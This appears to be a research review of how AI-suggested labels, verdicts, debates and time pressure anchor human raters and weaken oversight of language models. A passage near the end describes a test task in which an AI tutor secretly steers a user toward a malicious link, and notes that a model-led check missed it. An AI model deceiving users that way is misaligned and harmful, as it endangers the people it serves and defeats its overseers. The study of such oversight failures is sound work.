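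The film review task is most similar to labelling with suggested labels, and the AI drafts are closest in length to what labellers read, but these two tasks had the weakest results. The student experiment had the best results, but the students were revising their own proposals, which gave them knowledge and motivation that a labeller comparing two chatbot answers may not have.

All the experiments were also short. Workers in the meal experiment saw 24 scored pictures, and students judged eight suggestions. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time on meals and film reviews, and half of the suggestions shown to students were flawed. A labeller who sees one bad suggestion in thirty has less reason to keep checking for errors, and may come to treat a required reason or first answer as a formality.

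Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher, Riva, who expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate friction but ordinary users to abandon systems that demand too much thought. Paid raters can't easily abandon a system they are paid to use, but they can wait out a delay without reading, click the first answer at random or paste the same reason into every box.

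## Annotation experiments with labels suggested by a model

Annotators attach labels to texts, images or other data. According to *DALL* (2026), they increasingly check or correct a model's labels rather than write their own from scratch. Research teams disagree about whether annotators should see the model's labels first. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 pieces of text and then tried labelling without them, but the researchers went back to checking for the next 160. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators made a first judgement before seeing the model's labels, because the researchers worried about anchoring.

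Two large experiments show how strongly suggested labels influence paid raters, and what happens when disagreeing takes extra work. Neither tested consider-the-opposite.

### Labelling conversations about vaccines

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had online workers label quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. The workers chose from 20 labels for things a speaker might mention, such as "Family & Friends" or "Basing decisions on data". They could apply several labels to a quote or none. The quotes averaged 592 characters, shorter than many responses that preference labellers read.

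Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw labels from GPT-4, shown as a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI", or coloured highlights on the suggested options. Five workers labelled each of the 200 quotes in every version. The researchers also repeated parts of the experiment with Llama in place of GPT-4, and with conversations from Boston. In total, 410 workers made more than 7,000 annotations.

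The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the workers also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

| Workers who chose the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The labels that a majority of workers chose overlapped with GPT-4's to a similar degree in all three formats, so telling workers that the labels came from AI changed little. The format had more effect on unanimity. When GPT-4's labels were highlighted, 38% of them were chosen by all five workers, compared with 8% when workers saw no suggestions.

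Workers spent longer on each quote when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, an average of 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54 without them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding.

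### Testing GPT-4 on labels it had suggested

Researchers often use majority labels as the answer key for testing a model. A common score for this is F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are also in the key, with recall, the share of the key's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 when the model's labels match the key exactly, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. Suppose a model gives a label to 20 quotes, unaided workers give it to 10, and 6 quotes are in both groups. Precision is 30%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.40. Now suppose the workers see the model's suggestions and give the label to 16 of those 20 quotes and one other. Precision rises to 80%, recall to 94% and F1 to 0.86, although the model's labels have not changed.

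GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 labels was 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. On one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

GPT-4 would deserve the higher score if its suggestions had corrected the workers' mistakes. People probably miss some labels when they have 20 to keep in mind. In *WhoSaidIt*, a model correctly labelled an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as about vegetarian food, a label that human annotators had missed.

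The F1 scores don't show whether the suggestions helped. If GPT-4 and Llama each matched one correct set of labels at 0.79 and made unrelated mistakes, they would match each other at roughly 0.62, which is what Schroeder and colleagues found. But workers who copied whichever model they saw would also produce high scores for both models. Comparing the labels made with GPT-4's help directly to those made with Llama's would be more informative, because workers who were only catching their own oversights should end up with similar labels whichever model helped them.

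GPT-4's suggestions changed what the data seemed to show. By majority vote, unaided raters applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, while raters who saw the suggestions as text applied it to 19. A health department might draw quite different conclusions from the two counts.

### Trained judges

Schroeder and colleagues warn that specialists might be less easily influenced than online workers. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to check AI answers. The judges read a sentence from an answer and the passage it cited, then decided whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all. They agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they could see its verdict. They worked from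 scratch on 22 topics and saw GPT-4o's verdicts on 14 others, so the topics could explain part of the difference.

The judges were stricter than GPT-4o even when they saw its verdicts. When they worked from scratch, they found no support for 35% of the sentences, while GPT-4o found none for 18%. On the topics where they saw its verdicts, the figures were 31% and 19%. The judges' stricter verdicts weren't necessarily better, since an independent judge who re-examined 537 cases agreed more with GPT-4o than with them, although agreement was low with both.

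### Why a majority vote can't remove shared mistakes

Developers often collect several labels for each item and keep the most common one. If five people each have a 70% chance of choosing the better of two responses, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time.

Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of accepting a model's suggestion, and otherwise judges the pair alone with the same 70% accuracy. The table shows the results of this invented example.

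| | No suggestion | Suggestion is right | Suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's accuracy | 70% | 82% | 42% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 84% | 96% | 35% |

Voting favors the answer that most raters lean towards, and a shared suggestion can change which answer that is. When the suggestion is wrong, each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, so voting makes the result worse. Adding raters doesn't help, since a majority of 25 would be right only 21% of the time.

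If the model is right on 80% of items, the raters' majority answer is correct on about 84% with or without suggestions, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would see no problem. But with suggestions, nearly four fifths of the majority's errors are on items the model also got wrong, and a reward model can learn a repeated mistake more easily than scattered ones. Five raters are unanimously wrong on 6.6% of items with a wrong suggestion, compared with 0.2% of items without one, so high agreement between raters becomes weaker evidence that they are right.

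The example is generous to the raters because it assumes that the items the model gets wrong are no harder for them than other items. There is some evidence for the general pattern. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot in which annotators' errors were more systematic when they corrected a program's labels and more random when they worked alone. *Bias in the Loop* also points out that some studies reporting good results from suggested labels measured quality by how often annotators agreed with one another.

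### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues ran their own experiment on a task with known answers. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand and planted errors in some of them.

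The researchers varied three features of the task and assigned people at random to one of the eight combinations:

- People who rejected a figure either had to type in the correct one or only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Some people could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, on top of their £1.95 pay, and others had no bonus.

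Everyone then judged seven more figures, four of them wrong, and only these seven counted towards the results. Undercorrection means accepting a wrong figure, and overcorrection means rejecting a correct one.

| | Approximate overall rate | Effect of having to type a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | From 66% to 68% |
| Undercorrection | 33% | Up about 5 points |
| Overcorrection | 33% | Down about 7 points |

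The two accuracy figures are from the article's text. The other numbers are rough calculations from the accuracy for each error type and from a statistical model in Beck (2025), *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study. The small gain in accuracy disappeared after adjustment for people's characteristics.

Having to type a correction made people accept more of the AI's figures, both wrong and correct. The log-odds of accepting rose by about 0.2 for wrong figures and 0.3 for correct ones, so people got hardly any better at telling them apart.

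Beck and colleagues think people were avoiding effort, as survey respondents do when they learn that a certain answer brings follow-up questions. Having to type a correction may also have made people check their doubts. Someone with a vague doubt who can't find a better number in the table may reasonably decide that the AI was right, which would explain why people rejected fewer correct figures. One table probably accounts for most of the rejections of correct figures, because only 21% of people accepted its correct figure. Recognising it as correct required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

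When rejecting a suggestion takes extra work, people accept more of the AI's answers. This could even raise overall accuracy if the AI were usually right, but people would then correct fewer of its mistakes.

People caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for which figures count. Asking people why a figure may be wrong could prompt them to reread the column heading, but it can't teach them the rules.

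The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how strongly the AI's figures anchored people.

### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes to AI

The bonus had no consistent effect on performance, which fits the weak effect of incentives on ordinary anchoring. It may have been too small, or most people may have assumed they wouldn't win it. In the dissertation's analysis, people who both could win the bonus and had to type corrections rejected even fewer figures, but this result is hard to explain and could be due to chance.

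The accuracy of the first three figures also made no clear difference to how people judged the rest. Raters may still learn how far to trust a model after judging hundreds of items, but three don't seem to be enough. The fastest quarter of participants accepted the most wrong figures, while the other three quarters differed little from one another.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views were less accurate overall than those with less favourable views. They had about 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong figure and 11% lower odds of rejecting a correct one.

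These results don't show that developers should recruit sceptics, because the AI was wrong on four of the seven scored figures, which gave an advantage to people who distrusted it. If the same differences held with a better AI, the sceptics would lose their advantage once its accuracy reached about 75%. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from other people in ways that make them better at the task.

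In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos had teachers review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, randomly labelled as a person's or an AI's. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating with the AI label than with the human label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

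Schroeder and colleagues found that telling workers the tags came from AI had little effect. But the comparison was with workers who weren't told the source, and many of them may have guessed that the tags came from a model.

### The cost of disagreeing

Beck and colleagues recommend dividing the work so that having to make corrections doesn't lead raters to reject fewer suggestions. One group would judge whether each suggestion is right, and another would correct the ones the first group rejects. Rejecting a suggestion would then take the first group no more work than accepting it.

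The same reasoning applies to asking raters for reasons, although this is an inference, because people in the experiment had to type a number, not an argument. If a text box opened only when raters overruled the assistant, those paid by the item would lose money whenever they disagreed, so a request meant to make them think would probably make them rely more on the assistant. The request should therefore appear whatever the rater decides, as it did for the students in Tao's experiment, or before the rater can choose, as consider-the-opposite allows.

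If raters can answer "I can't think of any," one who has barely read the response can move on with a few words, while one who has noticed a flaw has to describe it. This brings back some of the incentive to agree with the model. A developer could even out the work by also asking every rater to explain their final choice in one sentence. An assistant that shows evidence without a verdict would avoid the problem altogether, since raters would have no recommendation to agree with.

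The review process can also discourage disagreement. If a second reviewer questions raters only when they overrule the model, raters will learn that agreeing saves them trouble. The developer could send the same reviewer a random sample of accepted suggestions, which would also help find mistakes that the rater and the model share.

### AI judges

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random and always below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with the note. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71. The note also gave the number of the attempt, so the earlier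 score may not explain the whole fall. In a second test, GPT-4.1 classified messages that another model had got wrong. It chose the right label for 21.6% of them without the earlier label in its prompt and 11.3% with it. On other messages, which GPT-4.1 had classified correctly without help, it switched to a wrong label 10.2% of the time when shown that label. Warning it to ignore the earlier label prevented the average loss of accuracy on these messages. But a similar warning did not reduce the fall in scores on the one text where the researchers tried it, and asking the model to reason step by step made the fall larger. Newer models may react differently, but developers can avoid the risk by leaving earlier scores out of the judge's prompt.

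## Oversight experiments that show raters the opposing case

A developer can have a machine show raters evidence without a conclusion, argue for both sides, or list other possible answers, instead of asking raters to think of objections to a model's answer themselves. Researchers have recently tested all three approaches on oversight work. These experiments come closest to a labeller's situation because the researchers paid people to judge difficult questions with help from a language model that was often wrong.

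### Evidence without a verdict

In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked single sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users. The workers could read the whole answer and search the web. Each of the 1,918 sentences had already been judged by three raters trained in fact-checking, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

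The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with it.

The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual workers were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided workers was about 11 percentage points more accurate. The main experiment concentrated on these sentences because a developer would want people to check them.

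Jain and colleagues divided workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different combinations of the fact-checker's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two outputs that were complete except for confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

The table shows how often individual workers in four of the groups were right. Figures marked "about" are rough calculations from the published results.

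| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

Search results and quotations raised accuracy by 8 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 points higher, which could be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more where the AI was right but lowered accuracy by about 16 points where it was wrong. Overall, workers who saw the reasoning and verdicts did not do significantly better than workers with no help.

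Evidence can be useful even when the AI's verdict is wrong. The AI fact-checker may have found the right web page but misread it, and a worker who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly. A verdict also seems to mislead workers more when it comes with a confidence score or the AI's reasoning. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw the verdict with either of these did significantly worse than unaided workers, while those who saw only the verdict did not.

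If the AI were right more than about 74% of the time and the effects in the table stayed the same, reasoning and verdicts would produce more correct labels than evidence alone. Jain and colleagues found that some of the more directive kinds of help beat evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. Higher AI accuracy is still a weak argument for showing verdicts. Workers who saw them would be about as accurate as the AI at 74% and would soon be less accurate above that, so the developer might as well use the AI's own verdicts.

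The benefit of evidence is also less certain than it appears in the table. Of the nine groups with help, only this one did significantly better than the unaided group (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons, there was up to a one-in-five chance that at least one would show a difference this large by luck.

### Raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated parts of the experiment with the same pool of workers, who had become better at checking facts. Unaided workers were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Practice had improved their accuracy about as much as the evidence had in the first experiment, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Workers who saw the fact-checker's whole output, including its confidence, were right on 70.0%, significantly less than unaided workers. Workers who saw the output without the confidence score were not clearly less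 accurate than unaided workers.

Practice may also explain much of the 2-point gain in the paper's main result. The AI labelled the sentences it was confident about, and people labelled the rest by majority vote. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences when the workers had no help and 91.3% when they had evidence. But the evidence group worked later, and people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In the final round, with practised workers in both groups, the combination was right on 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence.

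Professional raters are probably more like the practised workers, at least if they do one kind of task for weeks. Raters who switch between tax questions, medical questions and poems may improve more slowly, and evidence could remain useful to them for longer.

### A case for each side

Seeing two opposed outputs seems to have protected workers from the AI's wrong verdicts, but it also removed the benefit of the correct ones. Accuracy was slightly lower than without help both where the AI was right and where it was wrong, though either difference could be chance. Workers may have ignored the material, which was twice as long as any other version. The researchers also chose the best-scoring output for each verdict from the model's 50 runs instead of training it to argue an assigned side. Workers therefore always saw a polished case for the wrong answer next to the case for the right one.

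Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 online workers four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first chose between two possible answers to each question and gave a probability that they were right. They got 55% correct, only slightly better than guessing. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and could revise their answers. They knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. It had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

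Before this conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by a language model, one for each answer. Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. The conversation multiplied the odds that participants gave to the model's original answer by about three if they had read the arguments, and by about five if they hadn't. The planned test found no significant effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

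Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < 0.001). Each participant answered only one such question, so each group gave about 96 answers, and a difference this clear between groups of that size implies a gap of at least 20 points. Because overall accuracy differed by only 4 points, the arguments can have helped little or not at all where the model was right. Recchia and colleagues found no clear loss there either.

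If the result is real, it is what a developer wants from an opposing case, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities. Their average Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others. People who confidently defer to a model that is right three times in four do fairly well on this measure.

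The two groups together answered 72 of the 192 questions correctly when the model had been wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model had given the wrong answer when the researchers asked it but argued for the right one in the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or both. A newer model is likely to contradict itself less often, so this kind of questioning may catch fewer of its mistakes.

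### Debates and one-sided advisers

Much of the case for two-sided argument comes from research on debate, in which two AI models or people argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. But the researchers told the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always followed this adviser would be right 50% of the time, so anything that made judges less trusting had a good chance of helping.

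A real assistant is usually right more often than that, so to break even, an opposing case has to raise raters' accuracy on wrong advice by more than it lowers their accuracy on correct advice. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with debate, or any similar method, than when they simply heard a modern model argue for its chosen answer.

Jain and colleagues read the earlier research as showing that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a text only they can read. Preference labellers can read both responses in full, but they may lack the knowledge to check them. A debate could help by supplying that knowledge, provided labellers can tell invented facts from real ones.

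### Two or three candidate answers

Offering other possible answers is a milder way to challenge a suggestion. It resembles asking a doctor "What else could it be?", except that the model supplies the alternatives. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed online workers the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a brief explanation. The questions included graduate-level science, long stories, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. The main comparison used 122 test questions from those the model was least confident about.

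Individual workers were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% when shown the two answers, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model's main answer was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, though the second increase could be chance. About two thirds of the overall gain therefore came from questions the model had already answered correctly, where the developer didn't need human help.

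Workers adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. But when the model was wrong, workers did no worse on average than people without help, so the suggestions can't have led many of them to abandon correct answers.

The suggestions helped less after a majority vote. Voting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% among unaided workers, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% among workers who saw the suggestions. We would expect this if the suggestions led workers to make the same mistakes. A developer who collects three labels per item would have gained about 3 points from the suggestions, compared with about 10 for one who collects a single label.

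Xu and colleagues also read the 191 hard questions from which they had drawn the test questions. On 15, both suggestions were wrong, and the majority of workers who saw them answered wrongly, although the unaided majority had been right. These included humour questions and tedious logic puzzles, where workers may have used a suggestion as a shortcut. On another 20, one suggestion was right but the majority still answered wrongly. Among the science and reasoning questions in this group, the right answer was often the second suggestion, so workers may have anchored on the first.

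The comparison has two weaknesses. Only 46 people worked with the suggestions, compared with 420 in the unaided group. The instructions also allowed everyone to consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so some of the "unaided" workers may have had AI help.

### Hiding which answer the model prefers

If people anchor on the first answer in a list, randomizing the order should help. Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence. Committees that saw the candidates were still 16.1 points less accurate on Sonnet's errors and 7.3 points more accurate elsewhere, for an overall fall of 0.8 points.

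Raters rarely picked the right answer when Sonnet had ranked it below a wrong one. Among raters who picked one of the candidates in this situation, 11% picked the right one in Liar's Bench, a set of tasks about detecting lies by AI models, and 16% did in Attune, a set of comparisons between two responses in emotional conversations. Raters could not see the ranking, so they could not have been deferring to it. Sonnet may have written more convincing explanations for the answers it ranked first, or raters may have favored those answers for the same reasons Sonnet did.

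Of these experiments, Attune is the closest to preference labelling. Raters choose the better response in each of its 800 items, and the correct answer is the one preferred by the person who took part in the conversation. But raters did not see all of the earlier conversation, and on the half of the items held out for testing, unaided committees agreed with that person only 46% of the time. A "wrong" answer may therefore reflect missing context or a difference in taste.

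The candidates also seem to have made raters more lenient when they checked AI agents' plans for safety. Committees recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without the candidates and 81.2% with them, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. Overall accuracy fell by less than 1 point, but the shift could still matter a good deal for oversight, because missing an unsafe plan is usually worse than questioning a safe one.

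Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they ran the conditions as separate studies and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. The advice also differed from the answers they used to classify the questions. On two sets of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when the researchers tested it alone, but not when it produced candidates for raters. On one of these sets, FACTS, committee accuracy was 26.3 points lower when raters saw the candidates. Unaided raters may have looked up the answers, and seeing the candidates may have led other raters not to.

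The small overall loss in accuracy depends heavily on FACTS, which has only 300 of the 3,957 questions and for which the assistant lacked a tool it needed. Without FACTS, committees that saw the candidates were about 1 point more accurate than those that didn't.

### Letting a model choose what to question

A model can also flag claims for raters to check themselves. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had done well on a short version of the task. Each answered 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's argument for one of the two answers, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 had chosen the right answer 75% of the time.

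Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4 and ranked by importance. For a translation into Lojban, for example, the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two verbs that distinguished the possible answers. These questions resemble an instruction that names a doubtful claim, but they don't ask for reasons the claim is wrong.

The lists did not help. Freelancers who received them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for the others, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. In the first of the study's two waves, the group with lists did significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would send a non-expert in a useful direction, so the lists may have wasted time that people could have spent following their own doubts.

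Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and suggest that people took support for any of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. This is plausible, since a wrong argument can contain many true statements. But some questions may also have misled anyone who researched them, whether or not they saw GPT-4's answer. Separating these explanations would have required a large group that did the same research without seeing an answer.

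The study included ten people who worked without any AI help. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the other groups, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. This is weak evidence because the group was so small, but it gives no reason to think that reading GPT-4's argument first made the research more accurate.

A model that chooses what raters look at can also overlook what matters most. In another condition, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each task into smaller questions and pass the uncertain ones to people. One task was to decide whether an AI tutor was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening. The tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none about the tutor's behaviour. The final majority-vote answer was wrong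 on all 17 deception tasks in the test set. An assistant that writes objections for raters could similarly object to minor details and miss the serious problem.

### Reading an objection and thinking of one

Recchia and colleagues cite Lord, Lepper and Preston's work as a reason to expect benefits from showing people both arguments. But Lord and colleagues asked people to consider the opposite possibility themselves, while participants in these experiments read a case written by a model. None of the experiments compared the two methods, so we have to infer from other evidence how their effects might differ.

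A supplied objection helps mainly by giving raters knowledge they lack. A labeller who doesn't know the maximum dose of a drug can't object that a response exceeds it, however hard they think. The people who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues missed most of the errors that required knowing the reporting rules, and a machine could have quoted the relevant rule to them.

But people can also learn something from how easily they think of objections. The car experts found twice as many arguments against the high price as against the low one, which was closer to their own valuation. A rater who looks for a flaw and finds none has some reason to think the answer is right. A language model can write a fluent objection to almost any answer, so a rater learns very little from being given one. The rater has to judge how good the objection is, which may be as hard as judging the original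 answer.

A model instructed to object only when it finds a real flaw would be more informative, but it would often fail to object to its own mistakes. If the same model produces both the suggestion and the opposing case, whatever led it to the wrong answer may also weaken its case for the right one. A second model might help, but different models often make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and models' errors.

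Showing every labeller the same misleading objection may also lead many of them to make the same mistake, which a majority vote can't remove. Labellers who write their own objections will probably notice different things. Some of their objections will be poor, but the resulting mistakes are more likely to cancel out.

Writing an objection also takes more attention than reading one, since the workers who saw two opposed outputs could skip both, while a labeller who has to write an objection must at least produce some words. People may also find their own arguments more persuasive than a machine's. This would strengthen the effect of a good objection, but it could lead labellers to move too far from a correct suggestion.

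A developer could combine the two by showing labellers evidence without a verdict and asking them what in it counts against the suggested label. The evidence would give labellers facts they lack, and they would still have to decide whether those facts amount to an objection. None of the experiments described here tried this.

### The missing trial

No trial seems to have asked preference labellers to write reasons against a suggested label, but existing experiments each include part of that design. Attune used a suitable task, but its raters read candidate answers and wrote no objections. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students wrote reasons for their decisions, but they were judging advice on their own proposals, and their reasons could favour the advice.

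A direct trial would need to assign labellers at random to at least four groups. One would see no AI suggestion, the second would see only the AI's suggestion, the third would also read an AI-written objection to it, and the fourth would see the suggestion and write their own objection. Comparing the last two groups would show whether writing an objection helps more than reading one. Some of the pairs they label would also need a reliable answer from experts who had not seen the suggestion.

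## Long outputs, time limits and pay in commercial labelling

A trial with paid labellers would also have to reproduce their working conditions. In the experiments so far, most people judged a few dozen items at most, and few had an employer timing them or a reason to fear losing the job. Commercial raters often face both pressures, and the material they read can be far longer.

### What raters say about the job

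For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour. About seven in ten had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third said they frequently skipped tasks or passed them on each week because the time was too short.

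A former worker on the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read something "basically an essay length", grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired when the time ran out and the worker earned nothing for it. A worker at the contractor Telus had five minutes to check videos that could last three hours, and was paid for only five minutes if the check took ten.

The union circulated the survey on social media and through workers' networks, so unhappy workers are probably overrepresented. The respondents also included content moderators and search-result raters, whose work differs from preference labelling. But complaints about short time limits go back to at least 2023, when people checking answers from Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes for each, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked,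 and ‘scared’*. Conditions may also vary within one company's workforce, since Google's AI contract workers, up to 12,000 by an estimate in The Nation (2025), were spread across seven to ten contractors.

At the expensive end of labelling, a writer in the 凤凰网 feature joined a project in which each task took several hours and other workers reviewed the results. She had to install monitoring software, and the project stopped two days after she started. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised rates for law, medicine and finance work from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. An extra minute for writing objections adds 20% to a five-minute task but less than 1% to a three-hour task.

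### Ten seconds or twenty-five

Time pressure should make anchoring worse if people need time to adjust away from a suggestion. The main test of this with AI advice is the experiment on students' results that Collins criticises. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, then showed them 36 more students along with an AI's predictions. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. For eight students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction so that workers saw wrong advice on cases they should have been able to get right.

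Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The estimated effect was one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Over the extra 15 seconds, that interval runs from 1.5 to 27 points.

Collins points out that this barely reaches statistical significance. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance or published their data, so nobody can check whether another reasonable analysis would give the same result. They also told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and picked training examples to match, but it was right for only 58% of the students in this test. People who knew the true figure might have checked the predictions more carefully, even with 10 seconds. Beck and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that anchoring increases when time is short, but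 it doesn't establish that.

Workers disagreed with about 10% of the predictions the researchers had not reversed, whatever the time limit. If that figure is right, extra time helped them identify wrong advice without making them more sceptical in general, which is what a developer would want. Collins finds 10% too low to believe and suspects a mistake in the chart.

A second experiment, with 479 people, gave less encouraging results on the effect of time. To weaken the AI, the researchers hid three useful facts from it, including how long each student studied, but showed these facts to the workers. Some workers got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. The table shows how often each group was right.

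| Group | All students | AI wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds each | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and told whether the AI's confidence was low or high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

When the AI was unsure and wrong, giving workers 25 seconds barely helped unless they also knew that it was unsure. Even then, they were 18 points less accurate than people who did not see its answer. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the extra time and the confidence label, since no group saw the label without the extra time. Workers who got extra time without being told why agreed less with the AI's confident predictions too. The researchers suspect that seeing long time limits only on doubtful cases made the AI look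 worse than it was.

This mildly supports consider-the-opposite, which gives people something to do with the time. But workers in the first experiment could not move on until the time ran out, so they gained nothing by hurrying, whereas a labeller who finishes early can start the next paid task. The effect of having 25 seconds rather than 10 for ten facts about a student is also weak evidence about the effect of having five minutes rather than four for two long answers.

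### Checking a long answer

Reading alone can use up the time allowed. At about 240 words a minute, a typical speed for adults, two 600-word responses take five minutes to read. If the employer also asks for objections but allows no extra time, labellers have to read less of the answers they are arguing against.

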